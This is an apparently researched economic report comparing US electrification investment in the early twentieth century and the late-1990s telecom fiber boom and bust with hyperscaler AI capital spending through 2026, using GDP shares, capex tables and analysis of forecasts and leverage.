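The table compares this spending with gross national product (GNP), which was almost the same as GDP for the United States in these years. The GNP figures come from Kuznets's *Annual Estimates, 1869-1955*, and from 1919 on they match FRED's *Gross National Product in Current Prices for United States*. Ulmer's capacity figures stop in 1932.

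| Years | Utility investment ($ million a year) | Share of GNP | Generating capacity at end of period (million kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–1902 | 59 | 0.33% | 1.2 |
| 1903–1907 | 102 | 0.40% | 2.8 |
| 1908–1912 | 205 | 0.65% | 5.3 |
| 1913–1917 | 171 | 0.40% | 9.4 |
| 1918–1922 | 243 | 0.33% | 14.6 |
| 1923–1927 | 715 | 0.80% | 24.4 |
| 1928–1932 | 564 | 0.69% | 32.6 |
| 1933–1937 | 240 | 0.35% | – |

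For the years before 1920, the five-year figures are more reliable than the single-year ones. Ulmer estimated how much the value of the utilities' plant grew between censuses, corrected for retired and overvalued equipment, and used formulas to divide each total among the years. He tested the method on 1921–1932, for which the industry had reported its actual spending, and the estimates were off by an average of 16% for single years and 2.2% for five-year averages. His yearly series falls 43% between 1912 and 1913, where he switches formulas, so the real decline was probably more gradual.

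The industry's own surveys, available from 1921 on, show private utility spending peaking at $792 million in 1924, or 0.93% of GNP. Private companies did about 94% of utility spending, so adding municipal plants brings the peak to about 1%. The true figure may be a little lower, because the surveys for those years may include some purchases of existing plants.

The private utilities' share had been 0.19% in 1919, so it rose by about 0.15 percentage points a year. British railway investment climbed fourteen times as fast in the 1840s. Some of the utilities' increase was catching up after the First World War, since in 1918 and 1919 they had spent too little to replace what wore out.

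Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that investment in electrification averaged 1.1% of GDP between 1905 and 1925, about twice the 0.5% that Ulmer's figures give. He doesn't define electrification or cite a source for the number, but he is probably counting more than private utilities. Including land and municipal plants would add only about 6% each. Privately owned generators outside the utilities made up over 40% of American capacity in 1910. If their owners had spent as much per kilowatt as the utilities did, including them would raise the average to between 0.8% and 0.9%. That estimate is generous, because a factory's generator needed no long-distance lines and many factories gave theirs up after 1910. Electric streetcar companies, which Ulmer treats as a separate industry, invested about as much as the power companies early in the century, so they could account for most of the gap by themselves.

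A count of electrical goods would give a figure in the same range. *Statistics of Electrical Manufactures* (1907), a yearly estimate by the trade journal Western Electrician, valued American output of electrical and related products at $268 million for 1905 (1.1% of GNP) and $351 million for 1906 (1.3%). But these figures measure production rather than investment, and they overlap with Ulmer's because utilities bought some of the goods.

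The 4% figure for the 1920s is much harder to defend. Smith's *AI Buildout Set to Match America's Biggest Infrastructure Booms* takes it from a chart by the investment analysts Melius Research and doesn't say what the figure covers. In 1924, 4% of GNP was $3.4 billion, while all the private utility plant in the country, built over four decades, was worth about $4 billion at the start of that year.

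Adding factory motors doesn't bring the total to 4% of GNP. Devine's figures imply that manufacturers added about 1.8 million horsepower of electric motors a year in the 1920s. If each horsepower had cost about $270, the same as new utility capacity with lines included, the motors would have added roughly half a percent of GNP. Motors alone surely cost far less, so 1.5% of GNP is a generous estimate of peak spending on the power system and factory motors together. A count that reached 4% would have to include house wiring, appliances and a good part of the decade's factory building.

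Another possibility is that someone used the wrong denominator. By Kuznets's figures, utility investment averaged 3.8% of all American capital formation from 1923 to 1930. This is only a guess, but the same chart also dates the railroads' 6% to the 1880s, a decade too late.

### Local systems and cheaper plants

The industry began as many separate local businesses because a power company needed a franchise, a city's permission to run wires through its streets, and because the direct current from Edison's stations was expensive to send over long distances. A railway earned nothing until it had finished a line, but a power company could start with one station and a few streets and add capacity as customers signed up. Power companies therefore had less reason than railways to commit years of spending in advance.

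Alternating current made long-distance transmission economical after 1895, when the first phase of a large system at Niagara Falls was complete, so fewer and larger stations could serve a wider area. The steam turbine, which overtook the steam engine around 1917, cost less per unit of power, and its cost fell faster with size. But a large turbine paid off only with enough demand to keep it in use. Samuel Insull, president of the Commonwealth Edison Company, found that demand by combining small utilities and their markets into one system. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and provide free engineering and installation.

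Falling costs also kept investment low as a share of GNP while the physical system grew quickly. Ulmer's figures imply that utilities spent about $740 per kilowatt of capacity added from 1903 to 1907, and about $380 from 1923 to 1927, both in 1929 prices. Capacity grew 27-fold between 1902 and 1932, while the share of GNP that utilities invested roughly doubled. Factory owners with working steam engines may also have had a reason to wait, since utility power was likely to be cheaper in a few years.

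Many factories that electrified early generated their own power. In 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity ran on self-generated electricity, but by 1919, 57% ran on purchased power. Devine notes that utilities had more success selling to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already had generators, because few manufacturers would write off working equipment early.

### Why factories gained little from their first motors

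In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. A breakdown in the engine or a main shaft could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

The first factories to electrify replaced only the engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This could save money where water power was cheap, but it did not change how factories made their goods.

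Manufacturers then began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, because a department could shut down its motor when it had no work. But fuel for power made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the savings were less than 1% of total costs and gave manufacturers little reason to replace equipment that still worked.

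The large gains came from the third arrangement, called unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Owners could then place machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could move freely, and rooms became brighter and cleaner without the belts. The US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses without enlarging its building. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

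These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate the benefit to an ordinary factory. But they show that engineers understood the advantage by 1901, about two decades before unit drive became the usual method, so ignorance was not the main obstacle.

One obstacle to unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, was the cost of the motors. A motor shared by a group of machines needed only enough power for their average load, plus a margin, because the machines rarely all worked at full load together. With unit drive, each motor had to meet its own machine's maximum load, so the total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large. Another obstacle was that machine tools had been designed for belts and pulleys. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their models to individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still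 described built-in motors as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but ran at a nearly fixed speed, so they suited many machines only after manufacturers had moved toward more specialized tools.

The benefit depended mainly on the layout of the building. Owners who bought motors but kept the old floor plan gained little. To get the full benefit, they had to rearrange the factory or build a new one, so conversion moved only as fast as firms replaced their factories. A shoe factory in Maine, for example, was still using an electric motor to turn its overhead shafts in 1962.

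Utilities could probably have built more power stations in 1905, but factories were not yet ready to make good use of the electricity. For a growth model, this suggests that limited returns slowed investment more than the cost of building fast did.

### When productivity rose

Devine dates the productivity gains from electrification to the years after the First World War. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953. The change was sharpest in the 1920s. Between 1919 and 1929, output rose by 64% while hours worked fell by 5% and the capital stock grew by only 8%. Output per unit of capital rose by about half, after falling for four decades.

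Factories first installed electric motors around 1883, more than 35 years before productivity surged. Motors reached a quarter of factory drive capacity in 1909, about a decade before the surge. The shorter gap is more useful for judging how long an industry waits for a return on heavy spending, because factories had little electric equipment before 1900 that could have raised national productivity.

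The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 by comparing it with the slow effect of computers on productivity. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* summarizes David's explanation that separate motors allowed flexible layouts, then continuous production, and eventually the assembly line. David and Devine agree that the gains came from reorganizing the factory rather than from the motor itself.

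The timing fits their account, but it can't establish how much of the surge electricity caused. Nobody at the time counted how many factories used unit drive, so Devine infers its spread from technical debates, machine tool design and the growth of utility power. The year 1919 is also an awkward starting point, because wartime building had enlarged the capital stock and output may not yet have caught up. Electrification probably caused a large part of the surge, since the savings in space and capital are what unit drive should produce, but management and products also changed in the same decade.

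### How holding companies multiplied debt

In the 1920s, holding companies bought control of many local utilities. A holding company owns shares in other companies and may produce nothing itself. It could borrow to buy a utility's shares, and a second holding company could then borrow to buy shares in the first.

Suppose a utility has plant worth $100 million, paid for with $70 million in bonds and $30 million in shares. A holding company buys all the shares, borrowing $21 million and raising $9 million from its own shareholders. A second holding company buys the first one's shares with $6.3 million in debt and $2.7 million from its own shareholders. Whoever owns the second company's $2.7 million in shares controls the whole $100 million of plant, and the three companies together owe $97.3 million.

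If the plant earns 7% and all the bonds pay 5%, the utility has $3.5 million left after interest. The first holding company keeps $2.45 million after paying its own lenders, and the second keeps about $2.1 million, a return of almost 80% on its shareholders' money. If the plant's earnings fall by a third, the utility and the first holding company can still pay their interest, but the second receives only about $117,000 and owes $315,000, so it defaults even though the plant is still making money.

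Inflated asset values could weaken the pyramid further. *Tangible Assets of Public Utilities* describes the usual rule for setting electricity prices, which let a utility cover its expenses and earn a "fair return on the fair value" of its property. A higher recorded value could therefore justify higher prices. Companies could raise that value by, for example, selling a plant to a related company for more than it had cost. The Federal Trade Commission, which began investigating the industry in 1928, found $599 million of such write-ups at 91 operating companies, or 18% of the value in their books. Ulmer cut his pre-1920 estimates by 16% to allow for this. Without such an adjustment, estimates based on the old company accounts will overstate investment by about a fifth.

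Insull had built one of these empires, and it collapsed in 1932. Kshirsagar estimates that investors lost over $2 billion, close to what all private utilities spent on plant from 1923 through 1925. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935 to break up the remaining empires. The power stations outlasted the companies that had borrowed against them, with useful lives of about 37 years by Ulmer's estimate, or 40 to 50 by Kshirsagar's.

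Electrification in the late 1920s had much of the speculative finance of a mania but no investment boom. Utility investment fell from 0.93% of GNP in 1924 to 0.69% in 1929, the year of the stock market crash. Money that holding companies spent on existing shares went to the sellers and did not pay for new plant.

### How much of the fall was the Depression's

Shackell (2025) describes the 1920s as electricity's "rise, peak and bust" and warns that AI could repeat the pattern. The spending figures give only limited support to the idea of an electricity bust separate from the Depression. Utilities' investment fell by 18%, from $792 million in 1924 to $650 million in 1928, and then recovered slightly. It rose again in 1930, to $769 million, while GNP fell by 14%. It then fell by 83%, to $129 million in 1933.

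By Kuznets's figures, total American capital formation fell by 82% between 1929 and 1933, and so did utility investment. On this comparison, the Depression explains the whole drop in utility investment. The match is partly a coincidence, though, because Kuznets's total includes inventories, which businesses cut sharply. Spending on buildings and equipment alone probably fell less, so utility investment may have fallen somewhat more than other spending of that kind.

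The weakness in utility investment is clearer during the recovery. Price-adjusted American output was back at its 1929 level by 1936, according to DBnomics' *Gross national product*. In current dollars, total capital formation that year was 66% of its 1929 level, but utility investment was only 42%. If utility investment had kept pace with total capital formation, it would have been about $460 million instead of $292 million. Roughly three-fifths of the utilities' shortfall from 1929 therefore matches the general slump, and two-fifths was particular to the industry.

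Several things could account for those two-fifths. Utilities had added more than 8 million kilowatts of capacity from 1928 to 1932, just as demand from factories weakened. The failures of the holding companies presumably made it harder to raise money, and the 1935 act left their future uncertain. Part of the decline in private investment was also a shift to public ownership, as publicly owned plants grew from about 5% of capacity in 1930 to 20% in 1950.

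Private utilities spent less than it took to replace worn-out equipment in every year from 1932 through 1936, and the value of their plant at constant prices shrank by 8%. Adjusted for construction costs, their investment did not pass its 1924 level until 1948. That 24-year gap spans the Great Depression and the Second World War, so treating it as the normal aftermath of a technology boom would build the effects of both into a forecast.

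## What drove telecom and fiber investment in the late 1990s, and how did it collapse?

American telecom carriers more than doubled their capex from $55 billion in 1996 to $118 billion in 2000, then cut it to $57 billion by 2003. These figures come from the *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), a yearly tally by USTelecom, the industry's trade association. The 2000 peak was about 1.2% of GDP, slightly more than electric utilities invested in 1924 and about a sixth of the British railway peak. Much of the excitement was about fiber-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light through glass strands. Carriers laid so much that nearly all of it was still unused in 2002.

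### New carriers and borrowed money

Before 1996, most Americans could buy local telephone service from only one company, usually one of the "Baby Bells" that AT&T had spun off in 1984. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required these local companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals, and it let local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's businesses.

Hundreds of new local carriers started up, hoping to lease lines from the Baby Bells and win over their customers. Level 3, Global Crossing and others built long-haul networks, which carry traffic between cities. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a 2004 study by Doms for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that four companies had nationwide fiber networks in 1990 and ten did in 2000. The country's fiber routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Chicago and Minneapolis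 each went from about five long-haul carriers in 1990 to twenty.

Companies duplicated each other's networks because a network that joins twenty cities is worth more than two networks that join ten each. Any company that built at all had reason to build a large network, and each hoped to finish before the others. A telecom consultant told Gerena, a writer for the Richmond Fed's magazine, that every company in Washington, D.C., was laying fiber next to what another had put down the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging trenches.

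Many of the new carriers had little revenue, so they borrowed. American telecom companies sold more than $500 billion in bonds between 1996 and 2001. Equipment makers also lent carriers the money to buy equipment. The manufacturer could report a sale, and the carrier got a network without needing cash. But if the carrier failed, the manufacturer lost both a customer and a loan. Lucent, for example, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a new local carrier that went bankrupt in April 2001.

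The 1996 act cannot explain the whole boom, because spending was already rising quickly when it passed. Business investment in communication equipment grew by 17% in 1994 and 12% in 1995, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*. It then grew by 9% to 13% a year through 1999, and by 25% in 2000. Long-haul networks, where spending rose most, also depended much less than local carriers on the new rules for local service. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology as well as regulation. It also stresses how uncertain and wrong forecasts of the market became.

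### Did internet traffic double every 100 days?

The most influential of those forecasts started at UUNET, the division of the telecom company WorldCom that ran the world's largest internet backbone, the long-distance part of the network. UUNET's executives said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Government reports repeated the figure, and Reed Hundt, who had chaired the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fiber therefore could not possibly keep up.

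Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T Labs, collected what data they could find and concluded in *Growth of the Internet* (2001) that traffic on American backbones had roughly doubled each year since 1997, as it had in the early 1990s.

The two rates sound less different than they are. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, in a year. Over five years the factors are

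2^(5 × 365/100) = 2^18.25 ≈ 312,000

for doubling every 100 days, and 2^5 = 32 for doubling every year. After five years, the first forecast is almost 10,000 times as large as the second. The table applies both rates to the traffic of December 1996 and sets them beside Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates, in terabytes per month.

| December | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Estimated traffic |
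|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 236,000 | 6,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 3 million | 12,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 37 million | 24,000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 468 million | 48,000 | – |

The estimates are rough because most internet companies kept their traffic figures secret. Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year, which compounds to between a 14-fold and a 98-fold increase over five years. Even the top of that range is far below a 312,000-fold increase.

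The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days had been true for a while. As the public discovered the web, backbone traffic rose from 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 two years later, doubling about every 112 days. People mistook that burst for the normal rate, and the mistake lasted for years although it was easy to check. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million internet users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

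Investors also had more specific warnings. In a May 2000 talk, UUNET's Mike O'Dell described million-fold growth between 1993 and 1999, when the measured increase was between 1,200-fold and 1,900-fold. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008), a lecture comparing this boom with the British railways, points out that Global Crossing reported growth of two times a year while WorldCom reported ten. Investors could have asked why two companies in the same business disagreed so much. They had as good a chance to catch the error as readers of the railway revenue forecasts had in the 1840s, and were about as bad at catching it.

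Some people defended the claim by saying that it described capacity instead of traffic, or that traffic would fill whatever capacity carriers built. When the British academic network JANET doubled its link to the United States in May 1998, daily traffic on the link rose by less than a third, according to JANET's own statistics. The link went from nearly 60% full on a normal weekday to about 35% full. A press release soon after the upgrade had seemed to support the second defense, because it reported that afternoon use was above 80 of the 90 megabits per second available.

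Even a correct traffic forecast would have been a poor guide to revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko put American revenue from internet connections at under $25 billion in 2000, compared with around $300 billion for the whole telephone industry. Mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion while carrying less than a tenth as much data as the internet backbones. Customers paid far more per byte for conversations and mobility than for internet traffic, whose growth the carriers were counting on.

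### How capacity outran traffic

Carriers would have had trouble filling their fiber even at the true growth rate, because each strand could carry far more data every year. A laser at one end of a fiber flashes on and off billions of times a second, and a detector at the other end reads the flashes as data. Until 1996, a fiber carried a single beam of light. Wavelength multiplexing sends several beams down the same strand, each in a slightly different color and carrying its own data. A device at the far end separates the colors, much as a prism does.

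According to Doms, the best systems in 1996 sent eight channels of 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) per second each over a strand of fiber, or 20 gigabits per second in total. The best systems in 2000 sent 160 such channels, or 400 gigabits per second. A strand's capacity therefore grew 20-fold in four years, with no need to dig new trenches.

Carriers also dug new trenches, multiplying route mileage by about 2.2 over the same four years. The potential capacity of the network therefore grew about 45-fold (20 × 2.2), even if new cables had only as many strands as old ones, while internet traffic grew between 13-fold and 23-fold. The capacity estimate compares the best equipment of each year. Much of the network used older equipment, so the capacity in operation grew less, but the estimate still shows how quickly carriers could expand if customers appeared.

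One fully equipped fiber strand, running nonstop at 400 gigabits per second, could in principle have carried all the long-distance traffic in the United States at the end of 2000. It would have moved about 131,000 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated total traffic, including telephone calls and private company lines, at between 82,000 and 102,000 terabytes a month. Real networks need far more than one strand because traffic goes to many places and peaks at certain hours, but they did not need 320,000 miles of cable with dozens of strands or more in each.

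Customers also chose to leave capacity idle. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to the United States grew by 88% a year, to about 20 times its initial level, while capacity grew by 165% a year, to about 100 times its initial level. Odlyzko explains that users want the quick responses a lightly used link provides, just as people buy fast computers that sit idle most of the day.

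By 2002, companies were using only 2.7% of the fiber in the ground, according to *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), a section of the World Bank's *World Development Report*. The rest was "dark", meaning that nobody was sending light through it. This figure, often taken as a measure of waste, overstates it considerably, because most of the cost of a fiber route is in digging the trench and getting permission to dig it. Extra strands cost little while the trench is open, but a lot if a crew has to come back later. A sensible carrier would therefore have buried many more strands than it needed, and Doms warns against concluding from low use alone that the carriers were irrational. Twenty companies serving the same city are better evidence of waste than the dark strands in any one company's cable.

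### How much did carriers invest?

The table shows two measures of telecom investment. The first, from USTelecom, is the total capital spending of the main telephone, wireless and cable companies, including trenches and buildings. The second, from FRED, covers only communication equipment but counts purchases by every kind of business. Both are in current dollars, and the shares are percentages of GDP, based on Commerce Department figures.

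| Year | Carriers' capex ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Communication equipment ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | 0.68% | 70.8 | 0.88% |
| 1997 | 65.0 | 0.76% | 80.0 | 0.93% |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 0.79% | 87.1 | 0.96% |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 0.95% | 98.7 | 1.03% |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 1.15% | 123.3 | 1.20% |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 1.05% | 109.1 | 1.03% |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 0.66% | 83.7 | 0.77% |
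| 2003 | 57.0 | 0.50% | 82.2 | 0.72% |
| 2004 | 57.5 | 0.47% | 84.9 | 0.70% |

Carriers' investment as a share of GDP rose by 0.47 percentage points between 1996 and 2000, or about 0.12 points a year, with the largest increase, 0.20 points, in 2000. British railway investment rose about 18 times as fast in the 1840s, and electric utility investment in the early 1920s rose slightly faster, at 0.15 points a year. Telecom started from a much higher base than either because the United States already had a large telephone network to maintain. Well over half of carriers' investment at the peak was the kind of spending they had been doing for years.

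Doms added up the capital spending of publicly traded telecom companies and found that it rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. That gives nearly the same peak share of GDP, 1.18%, and an average increase of 0.11 percentage points a year.

Spending on communication equipment rose by 74% in current dollars from 1996 to 2000. Equipment was getting cheaper, so investment grew faster after adjusting for prices, and Couper and colleagues found that it more than doubled at constant 1996 prices. Even this may be too low, because Doms's research suggests that communication equipment prices fell considerably faster in the late 1990s than the roughly 3% a year shown in official statistics. The current-dollar share is the right measure of how much of its income an economy can shift into a technology, since it records what people gave up to pay for it.

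### Why published shares run from 0.8% to 1.5%

Writers who compare AI with the telecom boom use several different figures for the latter. Most of them describe the same spending.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 0.8% is an average for 1996–2003, which includes all three years of falling investment. The carriers' shares in the table average 0.82% over those eight years, so he probably used these figures or similar ones. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026) gives 1.2% for 2000 alone, and both measures in the table round to that figure.

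Kedrosky put the telecom peak at 1% of GDP, according to a column by Fox that Advisor Perspectives reprinted (the column gives the year as 2020, evidently a slip for 2000). He may have rounded down, or he may have used the Census Bureau's survey, which usually comes to about 90% of the total for publicly traded companies, partly because some of those companies also invested abroad. Ninety percent of $121 billion is about 1.06% of GDP. The World Bank's figure seems to be lower still. It describes AI spending of about 2% of GDP as more than double the telecom peak, which implies a peak below 1%, but the $121 billion it quotes for 2000 was 1.2% of GDP.

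The 1.5% comes from Odlyzko's lecture and is a measure of the whole telecom bubble, not an annual share. He lists the bubble's size as $150 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, next to £200 million, or 40% of GDP, for the Railway Mania. The railway figure is clearly a total for the whole episode measured against one year's GDP, so the telecom figure presumably is too. But carriers spent $393 billion from 1998 through 2001, the years he gives for the buildout. He likely counted only the excess. If carriers had kept spending at their average rate for 1996 and 1997, they would have spent $240 billion over those four years, $153 billion less than they did.

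A broad measure of annual telecom investment could reasonably reach 1.6% of GDP. Doms cites Commerce Department tables showing that communication equipment made up 62% of communications companies' equipment spending in 1997. At that share, carriers would have bought at most about $73 billion of the $123 billion in communication equipment sold in 2000, leaving at least $50 billion bought by offices, banks and other businesses for their own networks. Adding that to the carriers' $118 billion gives at least $168 billion.

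Businesses spent a total of $402 billion on information technology, including computers and software, in 2000. That was 3.9% of GDP, up from 2.2% in 1990. This total is the right comparison for everything companies spend on AI, but it covers much more than telecom. Odlyzko puts the money wasted on long-haul fiber at about $100 billion, or a quarter of a percent of GDP a year when spread over 1998–2001. Long-haul fiber is the part of the boom that people remember best, but it was a small part of what carriers spent. Most of the rest went into local telephone, wireless and cable networks.

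The carriers' capex is the most useful of these measures for a growth model because it includes construction and excludes spending outside the industry. By this measure, the share peaked at 1.15%.

### How much of the boom did falling prices explain?

Doms ran a test that bears directly on models of AI spending. He took the investment equations in the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy and compared their predictions with actual spending on information technology. The equations assume that firms buy equipment according to its "user cost", which is roughly what it costs to own the equipment for a year:

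user cost = *p* × (*i* + δ − π)

Here *p* is the price of the equipment, *i* is the interest rate, δ is the depreciation rate, and π is the yearly change in the equipment's price. If a machine costs $1,000, interest is 5%, depreciation is 15% and prices fall by 20% a year, its user cost is $1,000 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20), or $400. A year later the same machine costs $800 and its user cost is $320, so firms will find uses for more of them.

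This was enough to explain most of the boom. From 1994 to 1998, the model predicted that price-adjusted investment in information technology would grow by 24.4% a year, and it grew by 25.2%. After that the model did worse, predicting growth of 14.7% in 1999, when the actual figure was 20.5%, and 7.9% in 2001, when investment fell by 7.8%.

Doms estimates that telecom carriers were responsible for more than half of the increase in U.S. information technology spending in 2000 and over two-thirds of the decline in 2001, when they cut their own spending by $22 billion. He found little sign of overspending in most other industries. Labor productivity also grew faster after 1995 than in the two decades before, which would be odd if firms everywhere had been buying useless equipment. The telecom estimates depend on assumptions about how carriers divided their budgets, but carriers still had an outsized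 role when Doms varied those assumptions.

A model without mania can reproduce several years of very fast growth in technology spending, as long as prices are falling. It is less accurate for the last year or two before the peak, and it did not reproduce the bust at all. It left out a mistaken belief about demand in one industry, which price data would not have revealed.

### The collapse

The Nasdaq index, which contained many telecom and internet companies, peaked in March 2000 and had fallen more than 75% by October 2002, according to The Edge Singapore. Carriers' annual capital spending also peaked in 2000. In the 1840s, by contrast, British railway spending peaked two years after share prices, partly because shareholders were bound to keep paying. The new carriers had no such commitments and relied on selling more bonds and shares, so many could not continue once investors lost interest.

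USTelecom's series shows capex falling 6% in 2001, 35% in 2002 and 21% in 2003, a 52% drop from peak to trough. Doms's series for publicly traded companies fell faster and further. It dropped 25% in 2001 and had fallen a total of 60%, to $49 billion, by 2002. Part of the difference may come from companies leaving the stock market as they failed, which would remove their remaining spending from his total. The Census Bureau's survey shows a fall of only 7% in 2001, which supports USTelecom's timing. Doms doubted the survey at the time because so many companies were reporting deep cuts.

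Investment fell most among the new businesses. Capital spending by the new local carriers dropped by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002, and long-haul carriers, whose spending had risen the most, had the largest drop. Total business investment in communication equipment fell by only a third, since ordinary companies still needed phones and office networks.

By the summer of 2002, telecom companies had about $1 trillion in debt. Noam (2006) puts the worldwide total at more than $1 trillion and the loss in the value of telecom shares at $4 trillion. The World Bank counts 23 telecom bankruptcies in the wave that ended in July 2002 with WorldCom's, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Global Crossing had gone bankrupt that January, less than five years after its founding.

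WorldCom's accounting may also have distorted the investment data. In June 2002 the company admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary operating costs as capital spending, which made its profits look larger. If the industry totals include the roughly $3 billion recorded in 2001, they overstate that year's capex by nearly 3%, too little to change the shape of the boom. Insiders could see by 2001 that demand was missing, but Odlyzko thinks creative accounting delayed the financial collapse until 2002.

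The collapse had a modest effect on the wider economy. Spending on information technology had been adding about three-quarters of a percentage point to annual GDP growth, and in 2001 its decline subtracted 0.4 points from growth. The recession that year was one of the mildest since the Second World War.

### When did investment recover?

Carriers' capex stopped falling in 2004, and Noam also dates the industry's stabilization to that year. But capex has never returned to its 2000 level, even without adjusting for inflation. The highest figure since the bust is $102 billion in 2022, and USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) put the 2024 total at $89.6 billion, or about 0.3% of GDP. Investment in communication equipment did pass its 2000 peak, but not until 2015.

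These dollar figures make the recovery look slower than it was, because a dollar bought more equipment each year. At constant prices, investment in communication equipment at the end of 2003 was only about 11% below its level at the end of 2000, after a strong rebound that year. The long slump in dollars is the right basis for a model of spending, but a model of the network's size should use the price-adjusted figures, which show a short bust.

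### What later users gained

The fiber remained after its owners went bankrupt. Suppose a network cost $10 billion to build, and its owners needed $1 billion a year in profit to earn a 10% return. A buyer who gets the network out of bankruptcy for $2 billion needs only $200 million a year to earn the same return, and so can charge much less. This happened to Global Crossing, which listed assets of $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. In 2003 a Singapore company bought 61.5% of what remained for $250 million. Carriers that had avoided bankruptcy then had to compete with rivals that had shed most of their debts.

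Low prices for long-distance capacity helped the internet businesses of the next decade, such as video streaming and cloud computing, which send large amounts of data over long distances. Google and other large internet companies bought or leased dark (unused) fiber for their own networks. They still had to pay for lasers and other electronics to light it, but the trenches were already dug. Unlike AI chips, buried fiber stays usable for decades.

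Most households could not use this capacity right away because in 2000 they still connected by telephone modem. The glut of fiber between cities did not speed up the slow copper lines into their homes. After the bust, carriers spent an average of $66 billion a year from 2002 to 2008, largely on home broadband and mobile networks, and traffic grew as those connections improved.

In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling annually. The amount of unused fiber suggests it would take longer. With 2.7% of the strands in use, traffic had to grow 37-fold to fill them all, which would take a little over five years at that rate. Each improvement in multiplexing let a strand carry more traffic, which delayed the balance further.

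The value of this investment to later users is hard to judge. Odlyzko calls the $100 billion spent on long-haul fiber a waste, aside from some indirect benefit in forcing the industry to reorganize. The Edge Singapore argues instead that the builders were right about the internet but wrong about timing and scale. Both views fit the evidence, since a carrier that waited until 2005 could have met the same demand with fewer cables and better equipment. Later users got cheap capacity mainly because the original investors had paid for it.

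## How does AI spending since 2023 compare with the earlier booms?

The five hyperscalers are on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026, or 2.5% of US GDP. That share is a little over twice the telecom boom's peak and about a third of the British railway boom's peak in 1847. The hyperscalers' share was 0.5% in 2023 and has risen much faster than the share for telecom or electric power did, though more slowly than the share for railways in the 1840s.

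### What the companies have spent

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the worldwide capex that the five companies reported to US regulators. Its 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' guidance as of June.

| Year | Capex of the five companies ($ billion) | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
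| 2023 | 150 | 0.5% | – |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

AI spending in 2023 was $150 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP, though Wachter and Wachter don't give a share for that year. Spending grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 implies growth of 98%.

The 2027 figure is much less certain than the rest because no company had published a number for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts and commitments in the companies' filings. For example, the value of leases that Microsoft had signed but that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Wachter and Wachter also assume that GDP grows by only 3% a year in current dollars. At 5%, the same spending would be 3.2% of GDP in 2027.

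Companies have raised their plans since June. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the guidance that four of the five gave in late October. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is $720–740 billion, up from $690 billion in the June figures. Adding $65 billion for Oracle, which Fitzgerald does not track, gives about $795 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a July estimate, also close to $800 billion, from the data firm FactSet.

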